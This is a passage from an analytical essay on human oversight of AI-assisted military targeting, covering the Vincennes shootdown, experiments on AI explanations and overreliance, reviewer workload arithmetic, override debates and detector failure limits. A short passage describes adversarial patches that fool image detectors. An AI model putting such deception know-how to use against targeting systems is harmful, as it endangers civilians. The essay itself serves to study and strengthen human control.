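The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, but when it was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending. The investigators thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. The air-warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without checking the readout in front of him. Another officer had noticed the aircraft rising and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him and later turned the firing key.

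The Defense Department guide lists seven qualities of good information, and the Vincennes case includes a failure of each. The information was inaccurate because a real signal became attached to the wrong aircraft. The uncertainty in "possible F-14" was lost once the tag read "F-14". The large screens lacked relevance because they left out altitude, which the investigators considered one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. They were also incomplete. One showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, and Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was a few miles off centre, though his experience of other airliners also made this seem suspicious.

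Clarity suffered because the ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and then as 4131, and within about five minutes 4474 was the number of an aircraft 110 miles away. The investigators did not list this among the causes. Parsimony means showing no more than the user needs. After seeing a mock-up, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial data from the rest. As for format, the readout gave altitude as a figure, so an operator had to compare two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe proposed that the large screen show "ascending" or "descending".

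Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that it determined Rogers's decision, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Better screens would therefore have improved the passengers' chances, but might not have saved them.

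### Who was to blame on the Vincennes

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist still issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as Commander Lustig. Crowe argued that the officer's conduct was not culpable, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

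Lustig had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, so he cannot claim that the information was missing. But Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and Lustig was also handling the ship's radio reports to the task force. He seems to deserve some blame, but not much. The identification supervisor's share of the blame depends on whether anyone had taught him that the device did not follow the aircraft. The investigators asked the Navy to review that training, so they probably had doubts about it.

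The case is stronger against whoever accepted large screens that didn't show altitude for a ship that might have to fight near civilian air routes. The US Department of Defense called the performance of Aegis excellent because its data were accurate and it worked as designed. That is fair to the radar but too generous to the whole system, since the accurate altitude never reached the man with the firing key. The investigators partly conceded this when they recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft.

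### Do explanations help?

A modern detector could display reasons alongside its label, such as "tubes mounted on a rotating frame". Recent experiments suggest that such reasons often make people accept more advice without making them better at spotting bad advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings, with advice from an AI system that was right on three-quarters of them. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

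| What participants saw | Accepted the advice when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Separate verdicts made people accept more wrong advice. With explanations, the change was small enough to be chance, but they did not help people catch errors. Explanations did raise the share of correct decisions, because most of the advice was right and people accepted more of it. Even so, the group that saw everything decided correctly 66.9% of the time, less often than the AI system alone.

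That way of scoring is misleading for targeting. It counts rejecting a good tip and accepting a bad one as equal errors, but the first may let a launcher escape and the second may kill a farmer. A display can raise overall accuracy and still lead operators to accept more bad tips.

The separate verdicts affected participants' decisions only when the verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Agreement between two military sensors can be real evidence if they don't fail for the same reason. If both detect launchers by the shape of the tubes, a rack of pipe can cause a false detection in both.

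*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a larger harm. Participants made a choice, then reconsidered it after seeing the AI system's suggestion. Written explanations misled people without AI experience into switching to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading, at 59.0%. These figures come from the worst-affected groups, so they don't show how often the average user is misled, but they suggest that people familiar with AI can still be misled, though by different kinds of explanation.

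Seeing the model's answers can itself be a problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items for which the model's confidence was low. Showing them the model's two leading answers helped when the model was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. An interface could similarly ask an analyst, for example, what is on a truck bed before showing the model's label.

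Evidence seems to help more than argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or call for more research, which is close to the analyst's choice. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, but consulted them less when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation looked flawed, which gives little protection against a wrong explanation that looks sound.

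*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, which helps make sense of these results. An enlarged image of the truck bed beside a reference picture of a launcher helps an operator check the advice in a way that a paragraph asserting that the tubes match does not. Puscas also warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity that can weaken human control. None of these experiments tested soldiers or put participants under fire, so the percentages should not be applied to a targeting cell, though the warning against assuming that explanations protect anyone still applies there.

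### Answers in fluent prose

Chat-style interfaces make the problem harder because the explanation and the answer arrive as one piece of text. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) cite reports that the US military has built language models, including Grok and Claude, into Maven. They argue that natural-language output hides the computation behind it and makes it difficult for operators to question where the data came from.

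An officer might type a question about the truck and read, "A rocket launcher is leaving its firing position and heading for the village." This answer is clear and short, but it combines an observation (a vehicle is moving), an inference (it is a launcher) and a prediction (it is going to the village) without giving a score or date for any of them. A cruder display, such as a yellow box with a number beside it, is easier to doubt.

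*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgment of their own understanding, cites a finding that longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Fluent text can make people think they understand something when they don't. The review adds that explanations can help when they point out informative discrepancies, such as a vehicle whose tubes fit a launcher but whose wheelbase is too short.

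Asking a language model the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. The output is somewhat random by design, as Larwood and colleagues note, so two officers may get different answers to the same question. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct, since both may rest on the same bad record.

Citations are better, up to a point. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The mere presence of a respectable source may explain much of the effect. The researchers had vetted those sources, and a military database may not be as reliable. Woodcock and Dorsey discuss the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. According to press reports they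 cite, personnel had known for years that the relevant target records were outdated. A former intelligence analyst said that facility records went unreviewed for years despite a rule requiring checks every three to five years. An answer that cited such a record would look well sourced, so the officer would need to see the date of the last check in the same sentence as the claim.

### What the designer must show and what the operator must know

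As a rough rule, the screen should show whatever changes from one case to the next, and training can cover whatever stays the same. The analyst can learn in training that the classifier's output is always a guess, but the screen has to show her how old today's record is.

| | The designer must show | The operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and inference | The raw image beside the label | What launchers and pipe racks look like without a label |
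| Certainty | A score, and "unidentified" when it is low | What the score compares, and that it can be high for an unfamiliar object |
| Age | The date of each item | How quickly that kind of information goes stale |
| Filtering | That a filter is on, and what it removes | When to widen it |
| Mode | The current mode, at all times | What happens in that mode if nobody acts |
| Who did what | Whether software or a person attached a label | Whether a second opinion is really independent |

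A fact that never changes may still belong on the screen if operators tend to forget it under pressure and forgetting it could kill someone. Operators can learn in training how often the detector errs in given conditions, but a short on-screen warning when those conditions arise takes up little space.

If an item in the designer's column is missing, the operator is excused for not knowing it, unless she could easily have found it elsewhere. A designer cannot shift the duty to her by putting the information on page 200 of a manual. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons likewise requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Larwood and colleagues suggest asking during design whether people will use an output as its designer intended. The designer's answer alone is weak evidence, so real operators should try the interface and say what they think each item means.

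Designers should also make the system record what each person's screen showed. The Vincennes investigators could reconstruct much of what the other operators did at their consoles, but they could not extract the data from the display system that Rogers and Lustig used. They had to rely on memory for what the two men had looked at, and memory was unreliable. Several crew members recalled the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes showed that it fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

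## Whether the operator has time to judge what the system presents

A well-designed screen helps an analyst only if she has time to read it. Armed forces tend to describe the speed of AI-assisted targeting with a single figure, but these figures measure different things. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in his May *Written Statement for the Record* that targeting timelines in the war with Iran had shrunk "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Both may be true, but readers cannot tell from either how long a person spent deciding whether a particular truck was a launcher.

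That depends on four quantities:

- how fast data reaches the operator
- how long a proper check takes
- how long the operator has before nobody can stop the action
- how many items compete for the operator's attention

Faster data generally gives operators more time to think. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. If an aircraft will come within range of a missile battery in half an hour, a warning that takes 25 minutes to arrive leaves the crew five minutes to think, while one that arrives at once leaves almost the full half hour.

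Software can also shorten the check by collecting the evidence. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift. His estimate is rough, but if it is close, software could free hours for judgment. A commander can then let analysts look longer at each target or have them process more targets. Most public boasts about speed concern processing more targets.

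How long an operator has before an action can no longer be stopped depends on the target and the weapon. The consequence of running out of time matters just as much. If an operator using Maven doesn't finish a check in time, a launcher may escape, while a Patriot system in automatic mode fires even if the operator hasn't finished checking.

### Four reviewers and eighty trucks

Suppose four people review a detector's nominations and each proper check takes six minutes. The number they can check in an hour is:

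reviewers × 60 ÷ minutes per check = 4 × 60 ÷ 6 = 40

Suppose four people review objects that software has flagged as possible launchers. If each check takes six minutes, they can review 40 objects an hour. If the software flags 80 an hour, either the queue grows by 40 an hour or the reviewers have to cut each check to three minutes. Telling them to be thorough doesn't change this. The unit can double the number of reviewers, or it can raise the detection threshold so that the software flags fewer objects, though it will then miss some launchers.

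As the queue grows, reviewers soon start to miss the deadline. A truck nominated 15 minutes into the surge has ten others ahead of it, which will take the team 15 minutes to check. Its own check takes another six. If the truck drives off after 20 minutes, the reviewer finishes too late, and every truck nominated after it will wait even longer. Reviewers who see this happening have a strong reason to cut their checks short.

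Delays start well before demand reaches 40 an hour, because detections come in bunches. In the textbook model of a queue, where both arrivals and check times vary at random, the average wait is the probability that all the reviewers are busy divided by their spare capacity per hour. With 30 nominations an hour, that is 0.51 ÷ 10 of an hour, or about three minutes. With 36 an hour, which keeps the reviewers busy 90% of the time, it is 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 12 minutes. A unit that plans for that workload will therefore have long waits, even though it appears to have enough people.

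### The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

US Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour on the battlefield, as Probasco reports. A decision here means choosing or dismissing a target. Dividing that work among the roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell gives:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

The figures come from separate claims, and Probasco does not say that those 20 people reached 1,000 decisions an hour. The 72 seconds is the average time each person would have per decision if a cell of that size met the goal.

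Even then, it probably overestimates the time available for checking. Some of the 20 would be choosing weapons, coordinating aircraft or advising on the law. If five of them reviewed identifications, each would have 18 seconds per item. If all 20 reviewed and two people had to check each item, each person would have 36 seconds per item.

However, an average can hide a sensible division of time. Suppose reviewers dismiss 900 of the 1,000 items in ten seconds each, because the supposed launcher is obviously a haystack. That uses 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. If 500 items survive the first look, each gets a little over two minutes. The goal could therefore allow careful checks, but only if most decisions are quick dismissals. A hasty dismissal can miss a real launcher, which may also lead to deaths, but it will not result in a farmer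 being killed by mistake.

C4ISRNET cites an officer who said that a "target pass" now takes under a minute. That figure presumably describes how quickly a target moves through the system, so it cannot be compared with the six minutes a reviewer needs to examine one.

### A thousand targets in a day

The 1,000 or more targets that US forces reportedly struck on the first day of the war with Iran work out at about one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to check each of them. The conclusion would hold only if one person had checked them all, one after another. With more reviewers working in parallel, the same rate leaves far more time:

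| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Average reviewer time per target struck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 4 | 5.8 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours |

The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers. Stanley said Maven had over 50,000 users, with hundreds working on it at the same time, but a user isn't necessarily a reviewer and may be, for example, a logistics officer looking at a map.

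Reviewers may have had less or more time per target than the table shows. The table counts only targets that US forces struck, so if reviewers considered five nominations for every strike, each nomination got a fifth of the time shown. But a lot of the checking may have taken place before the first day began. The normal cycle for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, as CSET notes, and planners often choose fixed sites such as air bases long before a war. The record used for an early check can go out of date, however, as the one for the school in Minab reportedly had.

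US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days over the whole campaign, according to The Washington Institute. That averages about one every four minutes, much slower than on the first day. Later reviews could still have been more hurried, because more of the later targets were probably mobile and had to be found during the fighting. The strike rate alone doesn't show how careful the reviews were.

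### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Natalie Oliverio reported in Military Times (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026) that witnesses told Congress that day that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. In May, Stanley had presented the same acceleration to another part of the House as a success.

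The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a commander under attack may have very little time. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks in June, argues that an armed force cannot choose a fast AI-enabled method and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse the checks it skipped.

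When assigning blame, it is useful to distinguish deadlines the enemy imposes from those a commander sets. A ship's crew can't change how long they have before an approaching missile arrives. A commander who sends 80 nominations an hour to four reviewers could have given them more time. Some cases fall in between. The enemy decides when a mobile launcher drives away, but the commander decides whether to strike it before anyone has checked the target.

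Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. More than 200 groups and advocates backed it, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Concern about speed does not justify a halt by itself, since a unit can limit the number of targets nominated to what its reviewers can check. Human Rights Watch also asks that speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities. This is easier to turn into a rule because a unit can measure how long a proper check takes.

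There are also good arguments for speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises concerns about autonomous targeting but accepts that AI handles information at a scale and speed no human team can match. A slow process can also harm civilians, because the information behind a strike may be hours old by the time the bomb falls, and a launcher that escapes may fire on a town.

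### Too much work and too little

Time pressure affects how accurately people read images. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small and used scans rather than drone video, but in both tasks an expert searches images for something that matters.

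If the four reviewers' errors rose in the same proportion, they would make about four serious errors an hour when checking 40 items and about 21 when checking 80, so doubling the throughput would produce roughly five times as many errors. These figures are not a basis for predicting how a targeting cell will perform, but they show why a unit should measure accuracy at the pace it intends to work. A test in which reviewers take six minutes per item is poor evidence about reviewers who take three.

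Overloaded people also skip steps. An analyst with a full queue will tend to drop checks that seldom find anything, such as looking up the date of a record or asking for a second sensor, and her log of confirmations will look the same as if she had done them.

Too little work causes a different kind of failure. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the decline appeared within an hour, so a commander cannot solve the problem just by banning very long shifts.

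Automation is harder to monitor when it rarely fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system handled engine faults and sometimes missed one. Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but 33% when its reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most failures. This suggests that the lapses come partly from how people divide their attention. An operator with other urgent work will reasonably check a machine less often if it has given no trouble.

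People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Suppose that reviewers of AI labels behave similarly. They would miss 3.5 errors per hundred items from a detector that is wrong half the time, and 0.3 from one that is wrong once in a hundred. The better detector is still much safer overall, but an armed force should not assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as they did when the detector was bad.

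Staying vigilant was also hard before this software existed. Stanley describes analysts before Maven spending 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Software that directs their attention can spare them much of that work. The danger is that a unit will use the time saved to give them more nominations to review, or will leave one person alone at night to watch a screen where nothing happens.

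### Who does what, and how quickly

Function allocation is engineers' term for the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machines. In a common allocation for air defence, the machine detects, classifies and fires, and the crew stops it if it is about to make a mistake.

Suppose the machine fires four seconds after it classifies a track as hostile. A crew member might need two seconds to notice the new classification, five to compare it with the track's altitude and course, and one to press the button that stops the launch. That takes eight seconds, and even if practice cut it to six, the machine would fire first. The crew is responsible for stopping a wrong launch but cannot act in time, and any inquiry will find that a trained person had a stop button and did not press it.

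The crew can sometimes gain time by using information from outside the system. An attentive driver in the Uber car could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen before the software registered an emergency. A missile crew that follows civilian flight schedules may expect an airliner before the system classifies it. This works only if the crew has such information and few enough tracks to follow.

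If the crew does not have time to judge what the system presents, the allocation of tasks or responsibility has to change. The designer can make the system wait several seconds before firing, if the threat allows it, or require the crew's consent before it fires on any track near a civilian air route. The commander can restrict automatic mode to a sector that airliners do not use. If none of this is possible, the armed force should stop describing the crew as a safeguard against individual errors and place the responsibility on whoever authorised automatic mode in those conditions.

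Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, set out a scheme that helps here. They distinguish five levels of autonomy and give each a human role and a form of engagement:

| Level | What the person does | What engagement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Decides directly | Interpreting and validating outputs |
| Advisory | Decides, with some reliance on AI | Questioning assumptions and the model's logic |
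| Supervisory | Oversees and intervenes | Fixed intervention points and enforced reviews |
| Conditional | Designs and authorises beforehand | Built-in ethical constraints and lines of accountability |
| High | No oversight at the moment of execution | Validation before deployment, institutional control and limits in doctrine |

They consider passive monitoring insufficient at the supervisory level, which is consistent with the vigilance experiments. They also propose adjustable autonomy, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy where time is short. But a situation can be both high-risk and urgent. A fast aircraft heading for a ship from a civilian airport leaves little time to respond and could be an airliner, and the proposal does not settle whether risk or urgency should take priority. Commanders have to decide that in advance, because the crew won't have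 time.

### The dispute over last-minute override

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an AI system's errors in combat, because the stakes are high and time is short. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, little else is known, and a white van appears. Soldiers would look at how it moves, when it arrives and what is nearby. He reasons that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide people, and that human override is a poor safeguard if people are relying on intuition under stress and fatigue.

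He adds that any decision about the van trades one kind of error against another. A system that strikes more readily will miss fewer attackers but kill more innocent drivers. He wants senior people to set that balance beforehand, in line with doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law, so that it does not vary with the nerves of whoever is on duty. Operators would instead monitor the system as a whole and step in when it was drifting or producing strange outputs.

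Some specialists in the law of war disagree, though they accept that machines can outpace operators, that automation bias distorts operators' judgment and that long operations wear down their attention. They argue that operators still have real work to do once a system is running, because they guide it, observe it and terminate its action. Operators also authorise updates, supervise any learning in the field and check that the system still serves the commander's intent. On this view, the operator does not have to carry the whole burden of human control, because designers and commanders exercise judgment too.

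Both sides want design, limits on the mission and monitoring, but they disagree about whether an operator can also be a safeguard against an individual wrong strike. Santoro assumes that the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no information the system lacks. He is right when both conditions hold, and the eight-second crew shows why. But an operator may have additional information. For example, a patrol might radio that the white van delivers bread to the checkpoint every morning. If the operator hears this five minutes before the strike and can call it off, the override is worth having.

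Santoro anticipates the objection that war is too varied to model, and asks why a stressed human would handle a novel situation better than a system trained on extensive data. One answer is that a person can act well without correctly classifying an unfamiliar van, because she can refuse to strike until she knows more. A designer can build similar caution into software, but the software then has to detect that the van is unlike anything in its training data, and classifiers are often bad at that.

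Exercising all control before an autonomous weapon is activated creates a legal difficulty. The lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects. If so, nobody can fully meet this duty when activating the weapon, because nobody yet knows what it will select. A commander can establish that a detector identifies launchers correctly 98 times in 100, but a person or machine must still verify the particular vehicle the weapon selects. Sari treats verification as a set of elements that people and machines share, so his argument does not by itself require a person to approve every shot.

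Limits on the mission can make this difficulty much smaller. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. If only hostile missiles can plausibly appear in a sector, the commander has done most of the verifying by choosing the sector. The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening these limits. A commander who sends the same weapon into a city can no longer assume that whatever appears there is hostile. That assumption was the main reason control in advance was reasonable, and an operator with four seconds to decide cannot make up for its loss by checking each target.

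JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, want systems that require human input at specific steps of the targeting cycle. Such a system does not fire if the operator runs out of time. This strongly protects civilians in a district full of farm trucks, but it is dangerous for a ship under missile attack. The protection also weakens if approvals pile up, because a reviewer with 80 items an hour may approve each one as quickly as the screen allows.

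Whether override is a real safeguard must therefore be judged for each system. An operator with a video link to a munition that circles for 20 minutes can usually call off the attack, at least until the munition's final dive, and can fairly be held accountable for failing to do so. The Patriot crew member with four seconds to decide cannot be held accountable for the single launch, but she can be for leaving the system in automatic mode after it had classified three scheduled airliners as hostile in an hour, if she saw the classifications and had the authority to switch it off.

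## What operators and commanders must know about the system's limits

Boundary awareness means knowing where a system works, where it fails and where nobody has tested it. If a Patriot crew member sees her system classify three scheduled airliners as hostile, she has strong evidence that it is operating in conditions it can't handle. Ideally, she would have known about those conditions before her shift began.

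Situational awareness, by contrast, concerns the world outside the system. The analyst in the farm-truck case might know the road, the village and the truck's direction of travel, but not know that her detector mistakes pipe for launch tubes when the sun is low. Or she might remember every test result but not notice that the sun is setting. She needs both kinds of awareness, because knowing about a weakness helps only if she can tell when it applies.

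### Why the boundary is hard to draw

An aircraft's handbook lists a few limits for speed, altitude and load. Cockpit instruments show how close the aircraft is to most of them, and engineers can use well-understood physics to predict how it will behave in conditions between those tested in flight.

*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector's performance can degrade with changes in weather and other environmental conditions, urban layout, road networks, vehicle types, and the resolution, lighting and angle of the images. If testers divided six such factors into five levels each, they would have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations to test, far more than most test programmes could cover. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can test every condition. It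 adds that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, so a good result in one combination is weak evidence about similar ones.

Performance can also collapse suddenly. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search for missing people in aerial photographs, using photographs altered to imitate bad conditions. On one set of images, simulated rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they normally found. In simulated light equivalent to a dim dusk, they found nobody. On 300 real night-time drone images, they found 2 of 759 people.

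Operators also cannot judge by eye where a system stops working reliably. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but a detector found 39% of the people in one condition and 6% in the other.

As Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, this failure is silent, because a frame full of people the software fails to detect looks the same as an empty one. If a targeting team used such a detector at dusk to count civilians near a target, a screen without boxes could mean a deserted street or a crowded one. These were non-military detectors working on ordinary colour images. An infrared camera would help at dusk, but the team would still need to know in what conditions the infrared detector stops working.

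### What "95% accurate" means

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day, and 20 of them are military. A classifier correctly identifies 95% of the military vehicles and 95% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The classifier produces 49 false positives, which are civilian vehicles that it flags, and one false negative, which is a military vehicle that it fails to flag. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of military vehicles that it flags (19 ÷ 20, or 95%). Specificity is the share of civilian vehicles that it does not flag (931 ÷ 980, also 95%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (19 ÷ 68, or 28%).

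An operator told only that the classifier is "95% accurate" would probably conclude that each alert has a 95% chance of being right. She would expect three or four of the 68 alerts to be false, but 49 are. If a flagged truck looks to her like a farm truck, she might also think she is probably wrong, even though most flagged vehicles are civilian.

Precision is low because civilian vehicles are so common that 5% of them outnumber nearly all the military ones. It depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are military:

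precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same classifier therefore performs very differently on different roads:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

A unit that trains on an exercise range where half the vehicles are military will find that 95% of its alerts are correct. It may then expect the same on a road where only 28% of alerts are correct. To reach 95% precision on that road with the same sensitivity, the classifier could flag no more than one in 980 civilian vehicles, a specificity of 99.9%.

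Public figures for Maven seldom make clear what they measure. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts. The 60% figure sounds like sensitivity, but it may not be. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says that the first detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, which describes precision. Both figures are for older models, and even with those models, a commander could not have used either figure to work out how many farm trucks the system would flag in a given district.

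### Limits that change during an operation

Error rates from a test apply only while conditions resemble the test, and several things can change them in the middle of an operation.

The best-documented limits involve terrain and weather. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson says that the models used at the start of Russia's invasion in 2022 were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the US team had engineers retrain them overnight. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection, suggests that the problem persists. It found that detectors ranked differently on images like the training data than on images from other conditions, and that larger models were not consistently more robust.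 A commander who buys the detector that scored best at home may therefore get the wrong one for where the unit will use it.

Engineers can add software that detects such a shift and warns the operator. But *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that developers tend to judge this software by its accuracy and overlook how long it takes. If it needs ten minutes to detect a change in the light, a team that reviews 40 nominations an hour will have judged six or seven before the warning appears.

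Deception is worse than bad weather because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the system fails. A detector that misses 5% of launchers in tests could miss all of them once the enemy finds a covering that hides them. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a way to train detectors to resist adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to fool image-recognition software. In one test the hardened detector's confidence fell from 0.90 to just over 0.70 under attack, still above the usual detection threshold of 0.50. Under other attacks it ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, so even this detector sometimes fell below the threshold. Operators should suspect deception when other evidence, such as radio traffic, indicates a unit that the detector can't find.

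A system that works correctly can still produce wrong results if its source data are out of date, as reportedly happened with a target record in Minab. Tests seldom reveal this problem because testers usually supply correct records. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a hypothetical case study written with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a commander who follows a system's recommendation to strike and causes excessive casualties because the system's data on civilian movements were flawed. It suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of those data.

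Software updates change behaviour too, usually for the better. In a trial of Maven in the Middle East in December 2017, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time at first and about 80% just over a week and a handful of updates later, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. An operator who had learned how the system behaved in the first few days would have had an outdated understanding of it by the end of the second week. An update can also improve performance in some conditions and worsen it in others. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on darker images, the detectors found 6 to 19 percentage points more people in simulated dusk. But they did somewhat worse in other conditions, which varied by detector, and the improvement did not carry over to real night images. Operators therefore need to be told what got worse as well as what got better, and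 may need retraining.

Confidence scores often don't match accuracy. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the detections that score 0.8 are correct. Even a well-calibrated score can become misleading when the system is moved somewhere with a different mix of vehicles. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on images in which half the vehicles were military, so that a score of 0.95 meant a 95% chance that a vehicle was military, or odds of 19 to 1. On a road where 2% of vehicles are military, the odds before classification are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, or a 28% chance, but the screen still shows 0.95.

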